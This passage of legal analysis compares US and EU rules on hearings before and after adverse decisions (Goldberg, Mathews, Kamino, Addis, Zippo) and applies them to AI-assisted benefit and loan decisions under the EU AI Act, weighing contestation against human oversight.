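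1. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible discussed it with the recipient.
2. If the doubts remained, the caseworker recommended to a supervisor that the payments end.
3. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to request a review by a higher official, with a written statement if she wished.
4. If that official agreed too, the payments stopped immediately.
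5. The recipient could then have a full hearing before an independent state officer, and received back pay if she won.

Three officials could examine a disputed case before welfare payments stopped, which is more review before a decision than the AI Act requires for most high-risk systems. The US Supreme Court still found the procedure unconstitutional in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), because recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them.

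The main reason was that someone who wrongly loses welfare may have nothing to live on until the later hearing, and having to find food and rent makes her less able to challenge the decision. The city replied that most people did not challenge the end of their payments, so it was cheaper to hear only those who objected afterwards. It also expected to recover little of what it paid ineligible people while they waited for a hearing. The judges acknowledged these costs but gave them less weight. They could have added that the lack of a challenge is poor evidence that a decision was right, as the unappealed denials in US health insurance show.

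They also found a written statement inadequate, because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and a letter cannot respond to whatever the official turns out to consider important. The caseworker could not speak for the recipient either, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against her. A bank employee who reads a score and a file has a similar problem, since neither contains what the applicant would have said.

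### Mathews v. Eldridge: a later hearing for disability benefits

Six years later, the same court accepted a hearing held after benefits had stopped. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that it thought his disability had ended and why. He disputed this in writing, but his payments stopped that summer. He argued that Goldberg entitled him to a hearing first.

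The judgment, Mathews v. Eldridge, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces, weighs three factors:

- **The person's interest:** what she stands to lose, and for how long.
- **The risk of error:** how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an additional safeguard would help.
- **The government's interest:** including the cost of the additional safeguard.

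On the first factor, disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so a person who loses them may have other income or can claim welfare. The judges conceded that the hardship could be significant because a final decision took more than a year. Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

On the second factor, the decision usually depended on doctors' reports, which are easier to assess on paper than a welfare recipient's honesty. Both sides cited the share of decisions reversed on appeal, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on how it was calculated. The judges gave these figures limited weight because people could submit new evidence, and 30–40% of appeals involved a new medical examination.

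On the third factor, they expected almost everyone to request a hearing if payments continued until it took place. The cost might then leave less for people who deserved the benefits.

In both cases, the judges treated the full hearing afterwards as a reason to require less formality beforehand, so a good later remedy can make up for a simpler earlier procedure. But Mathews is weak support for having no earlier procedure at all. Eldridge had received notice, reasons, access to his file and an opportunity to reply before the payments stopped, and only the oral hearing came later. A loan applicant typically gets none of those earlier protections before a refusal.

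### The three factors applied to a benefit and a loan

The US Constitution binds neither a European benefits agency nor a bank, but the three factors still help to compare their decisions.

| | Stopped benefit | Refused car loan |
|---|---|---|
| What the person loses while she waits | Possibly rent and food | The job that starts in five weeks |
| What hearing her first would add | A lot if she knows the disputed facts, such as what she paid for childcare | A lot if the debt belongs to someone else, little if the model mistreats parental leave |
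| What it would cost | Staff time, and payments the agency may never recover | Staff time, but the bank lends nothing in the meantime |

The case for hearing a benefit recipient before the decision is strong, especially if she has little other income. Back payments may not repair the damage, as the Dutch childcare benefits affair showed.

A full hearing before every loan refusal would be disproportionate, but a procedure like Eldridge's could work. The bank could send a provisional refusal listing the entries that most influenced the score, and give the applicant three days to respond. She would spot the stranger's debt at once, and employees would need to spend time only on applicants who replied.

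Robodebt also began with a letter that invited a response, and most people in the pilot did not answer. But people who did not reply could end up with a debt, whereas an applicant who ignores the bank's letter is no worse off than if the bank had refused her immediately.

The Mathews test can overlook errors concentrated in one group, which is a weakness when it is applied to AI. The judges measured the risk of error across the general run of cases, not the rare exceptions. Suppose a scoring system is right 98% of the time and nearly all its mistakes concern people returning from parental leave. The test would give little reason to add a safeguard because the overall risk of error looks low.

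### Kamino: suspension as the price of a later hearing

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. National authorities have a similar duty under a general principle of EU law when their decisions fall within the scope of EU law, even if the legislation they apply does not mention a hearing.

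In the leading case on late hearings, two Dutch customs agents, Kamino and Datema, declared imported party tents as garden umbrellas in 2002 and 2003 and paid duty of 4.7%. The customs authorities decided that a rate of 12.2% applied and in 2005 demanded the difference without hearing either company. Both then lodged objections, which the tax inspector considered and rejected.

The Dutch government argued that prior hearings were impractical because of the number of demands and a two-day deadline for entering each debt in the accounts. It added that an objection could undo a demand completely. Dutch law let an authority skip the prior hearing for a financial decision only if a later objection or appeal was likely to remove all the decision's adverse consequences.

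In *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber), 3 July 2014* (2014), the CJEU held that a later hearing can be enough only if the person can have the demand suspended until the authority reconsiders it. An objection does not have to suspend the demand automatically, but national rules may not restrict suspension where there is good reason to think the demand is unlawful or where the person risks irreparable damage. If the person cannot obtain suspension, the authority has infringed their rights even if it hears them later.

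Suspension matters because it makes the decision almost a proposal. A company loses little by making its arguments after the decision if it need not pay until the inspector has considered them, but if it must pay first, it may be bankrupt by the time it wins.

Even when an authority unlawfully omits the earlier hearing, EU law requires a court to annul the decision only if the outcome might have been different with that hearing. Kamino and Datema admitted that the outcome would have been the same, since they did not dispute the new classification.

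"Might" is a fairly low standard, lower than the one Wendehorst and Dorffner describe for damages over a missing explanation. A parent with a receipt for the supposedly unpaid bill could meet it easily. Someone harmed by a hidden rule may not know what she would have told the authority, and an explanation under Article 86 could help her show it.

### Later rulings on tax, asylum and lighters

The CJEU confirmed the rule in *Prequ' Italia* (2017), in which an Italian importer had received ten tax assessments without, in its view, a proper prior hearing. Italian law did not automatically suspend such assessments but referred to customs law's general conditions for suspension. The court considered this sufficient as long as the authorities did not apply those conditions restrictively.

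The importer also had to provide a financial guarantee to obtain suspension. Customs law allows exceptions where requiring a guarantee would cause serious economic or social difficulties. A similar rule for benefits would need a generous exception, because a parent who has just lost her childcare money can hardly provide a guarantee.

The CJEU was stricter in Addis (C-517/17), an asylum case. According to ECRE's *Judgment on the consequences of a failure to conduct a personal interview* (2020), an Eritrean who already had permission to stay in Italy applied for protection in Germany, which rejected his application as inadmissible without interviewing him. The ruling, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-515/17 / Judgment* (2020) reproduces it, requires annulment in such cases unless two conditions are met:

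- the applicant can present all his arguments in person on appeal, with the same guarantees as in the interview;
- those arguments cannot change the decision.

The stakes help explain the difference, since a person sent back might face extreme poverty. The EU's asylum directive also expressly requires an interview. The AI Act contains no such requirement, so an affected person cannot expect courts to apply the Addis rule merely because a high-risk system was involved.

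The most recent case, on Zippo lighters, is about which measures trigger the right to be heard. In 2020 the EU imposed an extra 20% duty on a category of lighters in response to American tariffs. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the duty because the Commission knew the duty mostly affected Zippo and so should have heard the company first (Agence Europe, *General Court annuls additional customs duties imposed on Zippo lighters*).

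The Commission appealed. In FRA's *CJEU Case C-811/23 P / Opinion* (2025), Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the CJEU, argued that the Charter right applies only to individual measures, not to general rules, no matter how severely a rule affects one company. On 29 January 2026 the CJEU set the General Court's judgment aside and sent the case back, according to MLex's *US lighter tariff dispute with EU referred back to lower court* (2026). Del Vecchio (2026) reports in *Zippo’s right to a hearing wasn’t breached, top EU court rules* that the CJEU found no breach of Zippo's right to a hearing.

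A model that treats parental leave as unemployment works much like a general rule. A claimant could ask for a hearing when an agency applied the model to her, but probably not when the agency adopted it. Goldberg has a similar limit, since the judges had in mind recipients who dispute the facts or how officials applied a rule to them. A right to be heard is therefore best suited to correcting individual errors.

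### What this means for Articles 14, 85 and 86

None of the three articles suspends a decision, and neither an explanation under Article 86 nor a complaint under Article 85 obliges anyone to reconsider it. Neither would therefore qualify as the kind of later hearing that the CJEU accepted in Kamino. If a benefits agency stops payments without first hearing the recipient, it needs a procedure in other law that lets her object and have the decision suspended.

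Article 14 does not fill the gap, although the oversight it provides for can come before the decision. New York's three officials supervised each other's work, but the Supreme Court still required a hearing because supervision did not let the recipient answer the case against her. Similarly, an agency that has a trained employee check every score has not given anyone a hearing. Hearing every recipient would not amount to oversight either, because none of them can see how the system treats the others.

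The CJEU also does not appear to have settled whether the EU right to be heard covers a purely national benefit. A recipient could argue that an agency using a high-risk system acts within the scope of EU law because the AI Act regulates that use. The agency could reply that the Act governs the system, not the entitlement to the benefit. The recipient may not need the EU right if national law gives her a similar one, as Dutch law does in principle.

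Suspension would also help some people much more than others:

- **A stopped benefit** continues until the agency has heard the recipient.
- **An alleged debt** stays uncollected, as the Royal Commission recommended after Robodebt.
- **A blocked driver** goes back to work, which is fair if the fraud signal was wrong but dangerous if he was drunk.
- **A refused loan** stays refused, because suspending a refusal does not put money in the applicant's account.

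The solution in Kamino therefore suits decisions that take something away. When an organisation refuses to grant something new, such as a loan, a job or a residence permit, the applicant needs either a chance to comment before the refusal or a review fast enough that a reversal would still help.

### Contestation, oversight, or both

Legal scholars disagree about which safeguard should matter most, though less sharply than the labels suggest. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Kaminski and Urban were responding to American proposals that relied mostly on system-wide rules set in advance, and they want the right in addition to such rules. They argue against leaving redress out, which gives little support to a bank that wants to drop its checks.

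Marco Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) starts from the GDPR's right to human intervention, which could be a bare minimum or the central principle for AI that supports decisions. Almada argues that designers should make systems contestable from the start. Users and third parties should at least be able to "effectively seek human intervention" (Almada, quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021).

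Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that human intervention is not enough. He considers the right to contest the GDPR's most important tool against automated decisions, and takes it to mean more than having a person look again. Goldberg supports this distinction. A second employee who checks the same file has intervened, but the applicant has not contested the decision until somebody answers her argument.

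An obvious objection to relying on contestation is that few people use it. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others expected no response. The University of Melbourne's Pursuit points out that algorithms may also make too many decisions for people to review. Drawing on Almada, it proposes involving the people likely to be affected by decisions in the design. That could have exposed the parental leave rule before the bank refused anyone, provided that a parent took part.

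Other scholars doubt human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security that helps governments justify faulty algorithms. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review and approve this justification.

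Such a procedure might have stopped Robodebt, because the department already knew that averaging usually gave a different result from a manual calculation. It would do less for an applicant whose file contains someone else's debt, because a public review of a model doesn't check the entries in her file. Green's proposal concerns governments, and a bank has no comparable democratic process.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shares the doubt about human oversight but would reform it rather than give it a smaller role. Laux borrows from democratic government the idea that institutions should be designed on the assumption that the people in charge will fail. Overseers would, for example, serve limited terms and make decisions collectively. But Uber's description of its fraud team already included a decision by two people, and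 a second overseer adds little if both see the same signal and neither calls the driver.

Those who want both safeguards have the best answer to the problem of different errors. *Contestable AI by Design*, a poster on system design, describes a system that gives staff controls to override decisions, gives affected people explanations of decisions and ways to contest them, and lets third parties act for individuals and groups. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and proposes a group right to contest AI systems. This right would address the gap the Zippo case illustrates, because parents could challenge the rule itself instead of waiting for separate refusals.

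When a decision is subject to both human oversight beforehand and redress afterwards, each may become an excuse for neglecting the other. A hurried employee may approve a doubtful refusal because the applicant can appeal, and the colleague who handles the appeal may assume that the employee checked the decision properly. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could leave the people affected worse off. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports this warning.

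Recent work has not settled the dispute. Carney's 2026 argument for governance measures challenges those who rely on contestation. Fink's 2026 chapter suggests a way to combine the two positions, in which a deployer could have its overseers hear the affected person before the decision and use statistical tests to search for patterns. The AI Act allows this arrangement but does not require it.
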